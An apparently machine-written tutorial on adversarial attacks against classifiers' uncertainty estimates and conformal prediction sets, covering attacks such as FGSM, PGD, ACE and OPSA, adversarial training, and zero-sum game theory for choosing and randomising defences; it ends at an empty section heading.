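# Zero-sum games between attackers of uncertainty estimates and their defenders, and how the defender's best strategy is found

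## Uncertainty estimates, input attacks and zero-sum games

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a tissue type to a microscope image or a digit to a piece of handwriting. Most modern classifiers also output some measure of how likely they are to be wrong, called an uncertainty estimate. People act on these estimates. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who uses them to decide which of a model's tumour outlines need a closer look. An attacker who can alter the inputs slightly can distort the estimate, making a wrong answer look reliable or a right one look doubtful.

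The defender chooses the classifier and wants the worst such attacker to do as little harm as possible. If any harm is a gain for the attacker and an equal loss for the defender, the contest is a zero-sum game, and a theory nearly a century old describes what each side should do.

### Class probabilities, entropy and calibration

The commonest uncertainty estimate is a list of class probabilities. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number z_k for each label k, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive ones that add up to one:

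p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model predicts the label with the largest p_k, and that value is its confidence. With three labels, a model might output (0.93, 0.04, 0.03) for a clear image and (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) for a murky one.

Entropy condenses such a list into a single number, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k. It is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ K for K labels, when all are equally likely. The clear image above has an entropy of 0.43 bits and the murky one 1.22, out of a maximum of 1.58. Ledda and colleagues explain that the variance among several predictions for the same input can also serve as an uncertainty estimate. These predictions can come from a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights, or from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off.

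Softmax outputs add up to one by construction, and nothing in the construction makes them match real frequencies. Calibration is the property that they do. For a yes-or-no label Y and a forecast f(X) of the probability of "yes", Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call f perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X). Of all the inputs that get a forecast of 0.8, in other words, 80% should turn out to be "yes". The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecast and frequency:

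ECE(f) = E[ |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ]

Suppose a model gives half of its inputs a forecast of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. If "yes" is right for 70% of the first half and 60% of the second, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

Calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who ignores the input and always announces the overall frequency of "yes" is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one input from another. The ECE is also hard to measure. In practice people sort forecasts into bins and compare averages within each bin, which can never overstate the true ECE but can understate it badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which the label is always "yes" for the middle half of the inputs and always "no" for the rest, while the forecast rises from just under one half to just over it. With two bins that meet at one half, the measured error is close to zero, although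 the true ECE is one half. Changing the forecast to exactly one half everywhere lowers the true ECE to zero, even though this change can be arbitrarily small. These jumps make the ECE an awkward payoff for a zero-sum game.

The simplest way to repair miscalibrated forecasts with held-out data is to replace every forecast in a bin with the frequency of "yes" among the held-out examples in that bin. With K bins and n held-out examples, the ECE after this repair is on average at most √(K/(2n)), or 0.1 for 10 bins and 500 examples. The bound assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

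### Split conformal prediction

Instead of a probability, a model can report a prediction set: a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. The probability that it does contain the true label is its coverage, and the target is written 1−α, so that α = 0.1 asks for 90%. Conformal prediction sets the size of prediction sets from held-out data so that the coverage holds. The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, for which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short recipe:

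1. Train a classifier on one part of the data. Set aside n further labelled examples, the calibration data, which play no part in training.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly label y fits input x. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration example.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
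4. For a new input x, let the prediction set contain every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose nine calibration examples have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. Since (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth smallest score, 0.62, and a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.38. The clear image with probabilities (0.93, 0.04, 0.03) gets a set of one label, and the murky one with (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) gets a set of two. With a target of 95%, q would be the tenth smallest score, but there are only nine, so by convention q is set to infinity and the set includes every label.

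The guarantee rests on counting. Put the score of the new input's true label together with the nine calibration scores. If the ten examples are interchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The true label enters the set exactly when its score ranks eighth or lower, which happens with probability 8/10. The same argument for general n gives

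P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

and, without ties, a probability of exactly ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). With 500 calibration examples and a 90% target, the coverage is 451/501, or about 90.02%. The quality of the classifier appears nowhere in the argument. A poor classifier still yields valid sets, only larger ones.

"Interchangeable" here means that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, so their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, as do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent. An attacker who perturbs only the new input breaks the condition. Suppose the true label of the murky image is the one with probability 0.40. A perturbation that lowers this probability to 0.35 raises the label's score to 0.65, which is above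 the threshold, so the label drops out of the set. Keeping coverage under attack therefore requires additional methods.

Even without an attacker, the guarantee holds only on average over inputs, which statisticians call marginal coverage. A method that covers the easy 80% of inputs every time and the hard 20% half of the time has 90% coverage. A guarantee for each individual input would be better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can provide a useful one without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

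Coverage alone is easy to achieve. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, a set that lists every possible label always contains the right one. A prediction set is informative because of its size, which is small when the input is easy and larger when it is hard. An attacker can therefore target the coverage of the sets or their size.

### Perturbations and adversarial training

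A perturbation δ is a change to an input x that the attacker chooses, subject to a limit. The limit is usually a distance ε, and the set of inputs within reach is the ε-ball around x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

Three distance measures are commonly used for images. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L₂ distance is the Euclidean distance, and the L₀ distance is the number of pixels that differ. None exactly matches what people notice. The defender's problem makes sense only if ε is small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the ball.

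Small changes to pixels can have a large combined effect because an image has so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker adds ε to every input value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input value with a negative one. The sum then grows by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the average contribution per pixel is only 0.0007, but the total is 7. They claim that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. In their best-known demonstration, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, a network labels a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation of size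 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The four attacks that recur in the literature all use the loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the true label. One example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
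- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the input back into the ε-ball if it has strayed outside.
- Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of inputs shifted in opposite random directions, so the attacker needs only the model's outputs and not its inner workings.
- The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label, by minimising the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to fool the model.

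The standard defence is adversarial training: training a model on inputs perturbed to raise its current loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its aim as a single formula. With θ for the model's parameters, L for the loss and D for the distribution of the data, the defender seeks

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

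The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst perturbation of each input for a given model, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding the model with the lowest average worst-case loss. In practice, a training program alternates between the two. For each batch of examples, it runs an attack such as PGD, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already described such training as learning to play "an adversarial game". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants, so it matters that an opponent picks the perturbation. But the adversarially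 trained network's uncertainty estimates were still misleading on the images it got wrong, where its average confidence was 81.4%.

The inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss of a neural network is a complicated function of the input, and no practical attack is sure to find its highest point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD usually comes close to the highest loss that gradient-based attacks can find. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any particular attack gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. They attacked several published defences again, using SPSA among other methods. One defence that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation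 fell to 0%, and another fell from 75% to below 10%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues showed no comparable drop from its 47%. A defence tested only against weak attacks therefore has an unknown worst case, and a game that uses measured losses may understate the harm an attacker could do.

### Zero-sum games

A finite zero-sum game between two players is a table of numbers. The defender picks a row, the attacker picks a column without knowing the row, and the entry where they meet is the payoff, which the attacker wants large and the defender wants small. The rows might be classifiers and the columns attacks. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, set up such a table with the average number of labels in the prediction set as the payoff. An invented example with two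 options on each side contains most of what one needs to know:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Classifier 2 | 5 | 3 |

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice. If the defender chooses classifier 1, the payoff is at most 4; with classifier 2, it is at most 5. The cautious choice is therefore classifier 1, and 4 is the minimax over pure strategies, the smallest of the row maxima. Attack 1 yields at least 2 and attack 2 at least 3, so the attacker can guarantee 3, the maximin. The maximin is below the minimax here, and in any game it is at most the minimax, because the attacker cannot guarantee a payoff above the limit the defender can guarantee.

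Some tables have no gap, such as one with rows (2, 3) and (5, 4). The defender can guarantee a value of at most 3 by choosing the first row, and the attacker can guarantee at least 3 by choosing the second column. The entry where they meet is a saddle point, the largest in its row and the smallest in its column, and neither player gains by moving away from it alone. The original table has no saddle point. If the defender is known to use classifier 1, the attacker's best response is attack 2. The defender then does best to switch to classifier 2, the attacker responds with attack 1, and the defender returns to classifier 1.

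A mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the pure ones, ends this cycle of responses. If the defender uses classifier 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p + 5(1−p) = 5 − 3p against attack 1 and 4p + 3(1−p) = 3 + p against attack 2. Raising p lowers the first payoff and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 1/2. An even mix of the classifiers therefore keeps the expected payoff at 3.5 whatever the attacker does, which is better for the defender than the best single classifier's worst-case payoff of 4.

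Let q be the probability that the attacker uses attack 1. The expected payoff is 4 − 2q against classifier 1 and 3 + 2q against classifier 2. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the payoff is again 3.5. The attacker uses attack 1 only a quarter of the time, even though its column contains the largest number in the table. If the attacker used it half of the time, the defender could always choose classifier 1 and reduce the expected payoff to 3.

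That the two guarantees meet at 3.5 is no accident of the numbers. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always meet in finite games. Let A be any real matrix with m rows and n columns, and let Δ_m and Δ_n be the sets of probability distributions over the rows and over the columns. Then

min_{p ∈ Δ_m} max_{q ∈ Δ_n} pᵀAq = max_{q ∈ Δ_n} min_{p ∈ Δ_m} pᵀAq,

where pᵀAq = Σ_i Σ_j p_i a_ij q_j is the expected payoff. The common number is the value of the game. A p that attains the left-hand side is a minimax strategy for the defender; paired with a q that attains the right-hand side, it forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by departing alone. The left-hand side describes a defender who announces the mixture before the attacker chooses, and the right-hand side an attacker who announces first. By the theorem, announcing one's probabilities costs nothing, provided they are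 the right ones.

If the attacker learns which classifier the defender has drawn before choosing an attack, the even mix gives a payoff of 4 half of the time and 5 the other half, an average of 4.5, and the defender would do better to always use classifier 1. The guarantee of 3.5 holds only on average. When both sides play their equilibrium strategies, one round in eight still ends with a payoff of 5.

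The formula for adversarial training fits this scheme, except that its outer minimum runs only over single models. It therefore searches for the best pure strategy against an attacker who sees the model and responds. In the table above, that search would return classifier 1 and a guarantee of 4. We can't tell from von Neumann's theorem alone whether a lottery over neural networks could do better, because the theorem requires finitely many options on both sides, while network parameters and perturbations vary continuously. In some infinite games, the minimax and the maximin differ even when both players can use mixed strategies.

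## What an attacker of uncertainty tries to achieve, and how to score it

Before writing down a payoff table, we have to decide what its numbers measure. For ordinary adversarial examples the choice is easy, because the attacker wants a wrong label. An attacker of uncertainty can do harm without changing any label, in at least four ways. The attacker can make the model overconfident, so that people trust answers they ought to check, or underconfident, so that they waste effort checking correct answers. If the model reports prediction sets, the attacker can push the true label out of the set, which breaks coverage, or add so many labels that the set is useless.

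The clear and murky images from the previous section illustrate all four. The conformal threshold there admitted every label with probability of at least 0.38. The perturbed probabilities below are invented.

| Aim | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | Entropy falls from 1.22 to 0.56 bits |
| Underconfidence | (0.93, 0.04, 0.03) | (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) | Entropy rises from 0.43 to 1.58 bits |
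| Broken coverage (the second label is true) | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | The set loses the true label |
| Inflated set | (0.93, 0.04, 0.03) | (0.52, 0.45, 0.03) | The set grows from one label to two |

The first label keeps the highest probability in every row, so someone who watches only the predicted labels would notice nothing.

Some of these aims overlap. Making the murky image overconfident also removes its second label from the prediction set, which breaks coverage only if that label is the true one. Underconfidence does not always enlarge the set, though the two aims are easy to confuse. The nearly even forecast in the second row has almost the highest possible entropy, yet its prediction set is empty because no label reaches 0.38, so an attacker who wants large sets should not simply maximise entropy.

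### Attacks on confidence

Ledda and colleagues express the first two aims in one formula. Let U(x) be any uncertainty measure. The attacker looks for

δ* = argmin_{‖δ‖ < ε} γ · U(x + δ),

with γ = 1 for an overconfidence attack, which minimises the uncertainty over the ε-ball, and γ = −1 for an underconfidence attack, which maximises it. The true label does not appear in the formula, so the attacker need not know it.

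The overconfidence attack was implemented in two main ways. The minimum variance attack directly reduces the disagreement among the sampled predictions. The stabilising attack pushes all the predictions towards the label the model already favours. An older method pushes them towards the most likely wrong label instead. This is slower because the input has to cross the boundary between two labels, where the uncertainty rises before it falls.

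The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with PGD running for 150 steps and ε between 1/255 and 8/255. At the largest ε, the attacks reduced the variance of a deep ensemble to the order of 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout, although the two had started at similar levels. Accuracy did not fall under either the minimum variance or the stabilising attack. Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose categories the networks had not been trained on. Without an attack, the networks were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images. Once the perturbations of those images were large enough, the networks were more uncertain about the familiar ones, so a user who discarded the most uncertain images would have discarded the familiar ones first. The ensembles had only five members, and larger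 ones might resist the attacks better.

An attacker who knows the true labels can do more targeted damage by lowering the model's confidence where it is right and raising it where it is wrong. ACE, an attack introduced in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021), does this by computing the gradient of the confidence with respect to the input and taking a step of size ε in the harmful direction. If the predicted label changes, it shrinks the step and tries again. Very small perturbations are enough because the input does not have to cross a decision boundary, and the attack partly succeeds whenever a wrong answer overtakes a right one in the confidence ranking. After the strongest version of the attack on EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, about 20% of the model's most confident predictions were wrong.

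Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident about. The lender monitors the model's accuracy, so it would notice an ordinary attack, which lowers accuracy. ACE leaves accuracy unchanged while moving future defaulters to the top of the model's confidence ranking.

### OPSA, an attack on the size of prediction sets

The number of labels in a prediction set changes in whole steps, which gives a gradient-based attack nothing to follow. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, replace it with a smooth approximation, the soft set size:

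M_T(x; τ) = Σ_k σ((f_k(x) − τ)/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here f_k(x) is the network's score for label k, which is higher for a better fit, and a label enters the set if its score is at least τ. A label adds almost 1 to the sum if its score is far above τ and almost 0 if its score is far below. As the temperature T shrinks towards zero, the sum approaches the number of labels in the set.

The attacker usually doesn't know τ, because it depends on the coverage the defender has chosen. Bao and colleagues' attack, OPSA (for "optimal size attack"), avoids the problem by using the true label's own score as the threshold. The true label then always contributes one half, and the attacker maximises

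1/2 + Σ_{k≠y} σ((f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ))/T)

over the ε-ball. For small T, the sum counts the wrong labels that score higher than the true one. This count matters at every coverage level, since a set that contains the true label must also contain every label with a higher score. If the attack pushes the true label from second place to fifth, the smallest set that includes it grows from two labels to five.

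When the true label is ranked first, however, the number of wrong labels above it can grow only if the prediction changes. OPSA therefore tends to cause errors as well. A CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM classified 72.8% of images correctly when they were clean and 30.2% after OPSA, a drop that an accuracy monitor would detect.

The companion training method, OPSA-AT, divides each small batch of training examples into two parts. It attacks one part with OPSA and computes the conformal threshold from the other. It then adjusts the network to keep the scores of the attacked examples' true labels above the threshold and those of the wrong labels below it, while also penalizing the soft set size. Recomputing the threshold for every batch prevents the network from shrinking its sets just by lowering all its scores, which it could do with a fixed threshold.

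Bao and colleagues compared OPSA-AT with several other forms of adversarial training, including PGD training, TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, and MART, which pays special attention to misclassified examples. With ε = 8/255 and a coverage target of 90%, the average set sizes before and after OPSA were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
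|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.15 → 4.50 | 32.93 → 39.23 | 56.63 → 40.00 |
| TRADES | 1.51 → 4.02 | 8.81 → 32.30 | 10.91 → 44.12 |
| MART | 1.29 → 5.40 | 8.65 → 35.38 | 11.30 → 30.84 |
| OPSA-AT | 1.24 → 3.11 | 8.41 → 32.07 | 17.02 → 27.55 |

A defender who follows the minimax rule chooses the network with the smallest average set size under its worst attack. On CIFAR-100 that network is TRADES, by a small margin. No attack in the comparison raised its average size above 32.30, while ordinary PGD, the worst attack against OPSA-AT, raised OPSA-AT's to 33.85. OPSA-AT is the best choice on the other two datasets, and it has the smallest sets under OPSA on all three.

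In these experiments, the attack perturbed the calibration examples as well as the test inputs, so the two groups remained exchangeable and coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. Perturbing the calibration examples also moved the threshold, which explains how PGD training could end up with smaller sets under attack on mini-ImageNet. These figures don't show how far coverage would fall if the attack reached only the test inputs.

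### Which aims make a sensible payoff

A quick way to test a payoff is to check whether a useless defender does well under it. One useless defender always reports maximal uncertainty, with equal probabilities for all K labels. Another always returns the set of all K labels. Conformal prediction turns the first into the second. If a classifier gives every label the probability 1/K, every nonconformity score is 1 − 1/K, the conformal threshold has the same value, and every label enters every set.

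The defender with maximal uncertainty is unbeatable if the attacker's payoff is overconfidence, because no perturbation can lower the entropy. The one who returns every label is unbeatable if the payoff is the rate at which sets miss the true label. Turning the payoffs around only brings in other useless defenders:

| What the attacker maximises | Useless defender with a perfect score |
|---|---|
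| Negative entropy | Equal probabilities for all labels |
| Entropy | Full certainty in an arbitrary label |
| Rate of missed true labels | The set of all labels |
| Number of labels in the set | The empty set |

Combining sensitivity and entropy in one score doesn't necessarily help. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) penalises a model when its output changes under perturbation by more than a multiple of its entropy. A model that assigns equal probability to every outcome, whatever the input, never changes its output, so its penalty is zero. The paper's training method also includes the usual loss on the true label, and only that loss rules out such a model.

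For probability forecasts, the remedy is a proper loss, a penalty that is smallest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. One example is the logarithmic loss, −log₂ p_y, where y is the true label. The useless defender, which always gives three labels equal probability, has a loss of 1.58 bits on every input, whatever the attacker does. If the first label is correct for the clear image, the attack in the last row of the opening table raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.94 bits, still below the useless defender's loss. The loss is infinite when a defender is fully certain of a wrong label.

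The loss has to take account of all the labels. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) works with the top-label Brier score, the squared difference between the model's confidence and 1 if its prediction is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that no perturbation in the ball can change the predictions, and that the confidence for input n can vary only between l_n and u_n. Let c_n be 1 if prediction n is right and 0 otherwise. The worst possible score over N inputs is then

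(1/N) Σ_n [ c_n (1 − l_n)² + (1 − c_n) u_n² ].

The attacker lowers the confidence of each right answer to its lower limit and raises that of each wrong answer to its upper limit, as ACE tries to do, and can treat each input separately. The top-label score works well while the predictions are fixed, but when the defender also chooses the classifier, it can rank a useless defender above a good classifier. With ten equally common labels, a defender who always reports a confidence of 0.1 is wrong 90% of the time and scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 scores 0.16, which is worse. The full Brier score, Σ_k (p_k − 1[y = k])², adds up the squared errors for all the labels, and the useless defender scores 0.9 under it.

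Prediction sets need a constraint instead. The defender minimises the average set size subject to a coverage of at least 1 − α under attack. The empty set violates this constraint, while the set of all labels satisfies it but has the largest possible size. The constraint can also be replaced by a penalty c whenever the set misses the true label, but c must be large enough. A defender who returns one label and is right with probability a under attack has an average loss of 1 + c(1 − a). The empty set has a loss of c, so returning one label is better only if ca is greater than 1.

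The same device works for a model that may decline to answer. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) aim to minimise the error rate on answered inputs under attack, while requiring the model to answer more than a fixed share of all inputs. A defender whose uncertainty is always above the threshold for answering fails this requirement because it answers nothing.

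Calibration error fails the test too, since a forecaster who ignores the input can be perfectly calibrated. It is also hard to apply in a game over individual inputs, because calibration compares a forecast with a frequency, and a single input has no frequency. Suppose a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer, each with a confidence of 0.5. If both fall into one wide bin, the calibration error is zero. If the attacker lowers the confidence in the right answer to 0.3 and raises the confidence in the wrong one to 0.7, the average is still 0.5 and the error is still zero, although both confidences have become worse. Raising both to 0.7 instead would produce an error of 0.2. With narrower bins that separate the two answers, the first attack would produce an error of 0.7.

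The best perturbation of one input thus depends on the other inputs and on the bins. The formula for adversarial training averages separate losses, each with its own inner maximum, but calibration error is not such an average. Attackers of calibration get around this by perturbing each input separately. For instance, the "maximum miscalibration attack" of Obadinma and colleagues raises or lowers each confidence by the same rule as ACE.

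### Does ordinary adversarial training protect uncertainty?

Adversarial training helps protect a model's predicted labels from attack, and it might also protect its uncertainty estimates. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested this on 23 models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that resist label-changing attacks. Fifteen classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet images. For each of 8,000 images per dataset, they searched for the lowest and highest entropy that a perturbation could produce, and called the difference the uncertainty span.

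The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet. These figures leave out one CIFAR-10 model with a span of 0.15, because its design is known to mislead gradient-based attacks. If the entropies are in natural logarithms, as is customary, their maximum is 2.30 for ten labels and 6.91 for a thousand, so the attacker still controlled about 15% to 40% of the possible range. The models also tended to be underconfident before any attack, which gave them some protection against the overconfidence attack. After that attack, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models were overconfident on balance.

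The paper offers a theoretical reason for this underconfidence. Take a problem with two labels, A and B, and an input for which A is true with probability z. Ordinary training with the logarithmic loss leads to the forecast p = z for label A. Now suppose that an attacker can always lower the probability of the true label by a fixed amount b. The expected loss becomes

−z log(p − b) − (1 − z) log(1 − p − b).

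Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = z − b(2z − 1), or equivalently

p − 1/2 = (1 − 2b)(z − 1/2).

The attacker's presence moves the best forecast towards one half. With z = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the best forecast is 0.82. According to Ledda and colleagues, an overconfidence attack then has to lower the entropy by more, because the entropy starts higher. An underconfidence attack can reach the maximum entropy only at the boundary between the two labels, and adversarial training is meant to keep inputs away from that boundary.

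The formula assumes that b stays the same whatever forecast the defender chooses and that training reaches an equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues call such results a compass and not an ultimate theory. An input kept away from the boundary can still have entropy close to the maximum.

The span can also mislead, since a model that ignores its input has a span of zero. Similarly, the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span ranks only thirteenth of 15 for accuracy under attack and is the most underconfident. The model with the largest span ranks eighth. Ledda and colleagues also mixed in images from unfamiliar categories and attacked those. For the eighth-ranked model, an unfamiliar image had a higher entropy than a familiar one in 84% of random pairs before the attack but in only 35% afterwards, which is worse than guessing. For five other models, this figure fell from about 82% to between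 64% and 68%.

A narrow span therefore does not guarantee that uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. Sournac and colleagues' benchmark measures that separation directly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with six existing methods under identical conditions, then attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong label-changing attacks. Their main measure of uncertainty, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that the model both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. Lower is better.

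Accuracy under attack and good uncertainty estimates were only weakly related. IKL-AT, a newer method, raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.05% with plain adversarial training to 69.90%, but its AUGRC got worse, from 7.85 to 8.00. In one set of runs, three of the strongest methods could answer only 18% to 26% of the attacked images while keeping at most 5% of their answers wrong.

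Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training as a remedy. The network outputs a positive amount of evidence a_k for each label, and the probability of label k is a_k divided by the total. The amounts (4, 2, 2) and (40, 20, 20) give the same probabilities, but the second forecast rests on more evidence. During training, the attacker perturbs the image to move the logarithms of the a_k as far as possible from their clean values, and the defender minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty on this movement. If no logarithm moves by more than ρ, no probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), which is about 1.22 for ρ = 0.1.

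The method raised average accuracy to 71.84% and lowered AUGRC to 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for the best earlier method. The penalty is essential, since accuracy fell to 20% in one test without it. The special attacker seems to matter less, since replacing it with an ordinary attack on the label improved AUGRC in the same test from 6.67 to 6.38.

All these evaluations used attacks that try to change the label, so they measure whether the model is uncertain about the resulting errors. They don't measure how well a network trained this way would resist ACE or an attack on its entropy. The evidence so far suggests that adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move a model's uncertainty, but that a defender who needs the model to be uncertain about its wrong answers has to include that aim in the payoff.

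## The game over classifiers and perturbations, and when the defender should randomise

Once the payoff is fixed, the game depends on what each player can choose and what each knows when choosing. Drawing a classifier at random can halve the defender's loss against an attacker who doesn't see the draw, but doesn't reduce it against one who does. Most of the theory and most of the examples below use the simplest payoff, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

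### Strategies, payoff and order of play

The defender chooses either a single classifier θ from a set Θ, such as all possible weight settings of one neural network, or a distribution μ over Θ, from which it draws a classifier for each input.

A pure strategy for the attacker is a perturbation map, a rule that sends each labelled example (x, y) to some input in the ε-ball around x. The rule may use the true label, which many real attackers don't know. A randomised attacker draws the new input from a probability distribution over the ball. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) covers both cases by letting the attacker choose the distribution Q of the perturbed examples. If D is the distribution of the clean data, the attacker chooses Q from A_ε(D), the set of all distributions the attacker can produce by moving each input at most ε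 and keeping its label. For example, if 10% of the data sit at one point, the attacker may move all of them to the left, or half to the left and half to the right.

With L(θ, x, y) for the loss, the expected payoff is

J(μ, Q) = E_(θ∼μ) E_((x′,y)∼Q) [ L(θ, x′, y) ].

The defender and the attacker face the problems

inf_μ sup_(Q ∈ A_ε(D)) J(μ, Q)  and  sup_(Q ∈ A_ε(D)) inf_μ J(μ, Q).

Inf and sup mean the minimum and the maximum, except that a player may only be able to come arbitrarily close to them. In the inf-sup problem the defender commits to μ first, which fits a deployed model that the attacker has had time to study. The sup-inf problem has the attacker commit first and fits an attacker whose perturbations must work on a classifier they have never seen. As in a finite table, the sup-inf value is at most the inf-sup value.

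An attacker who already knows μ has no use for randomness. If some point in the ball does the most damage on average over μ, no lottery over points can do more. The defender's worst-case loss is therefore

R(μ) = E_((x,y)∼D) [ sup_(x′ ∈ B(x,ε)) E_(θ∼μ) L(θ, x′, y) ].

In this formula the attacker picks x′ before the defender draws θ. An attacker who sees the draw can pick a different x′ for each θ, which moves the supremum inside the average over θ. The loss then becomes E_(θ∼μ)[R(θ)], the average of the classifiers' worst-case losses. This average is never below the smallest R(θ), so a defender whose draws are visible should use the single classifier with the smallest worst-case loss.

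*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defender's classifiers, including their gradients, but cannot see or influence which one is drawn. In practice, the defender must therefore draw again for every input, out of the attacker's sight. A defender who draws once and keeps using the same classifier has in effect chosen a pure strategy, which the attacker can discover by probing.

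### Games with infinitely many options

Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover infinite games like this one, and they can lack a value. Suppose both players name a whole number at the same time, and the attacker wins 1 if theirs is larger and 0 otherwise. Whatever distribution the defender announces, the attacker can name a number large enough to win with probability as close to 1 as they like, so the inf-sup value is 1. If the attacker announces a distribution first instead, the same reasoning gives a sup-inf value of 0. Since the two differ, the game has no value even with mixed strategies.

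Minimax theorems for infinite games exclude such cases by requiring at least one player's strategies to form a compact set. Roughly, a sequence of ever better choices cannot grow without bound or converge to a choice that the rules forbid. The theorems also require that the payoff not suddenly become worse for that player at the limit of such a sequence.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, set up the game between classifiers and perturbation maps in its infinite form. They concluded that the known theorems require assumptions that don't hold in their setting. They left open whether a mixed equilibrium exists and studied the game with pure strategies.

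### A penalised attacker and the lack of a pure equilibrium

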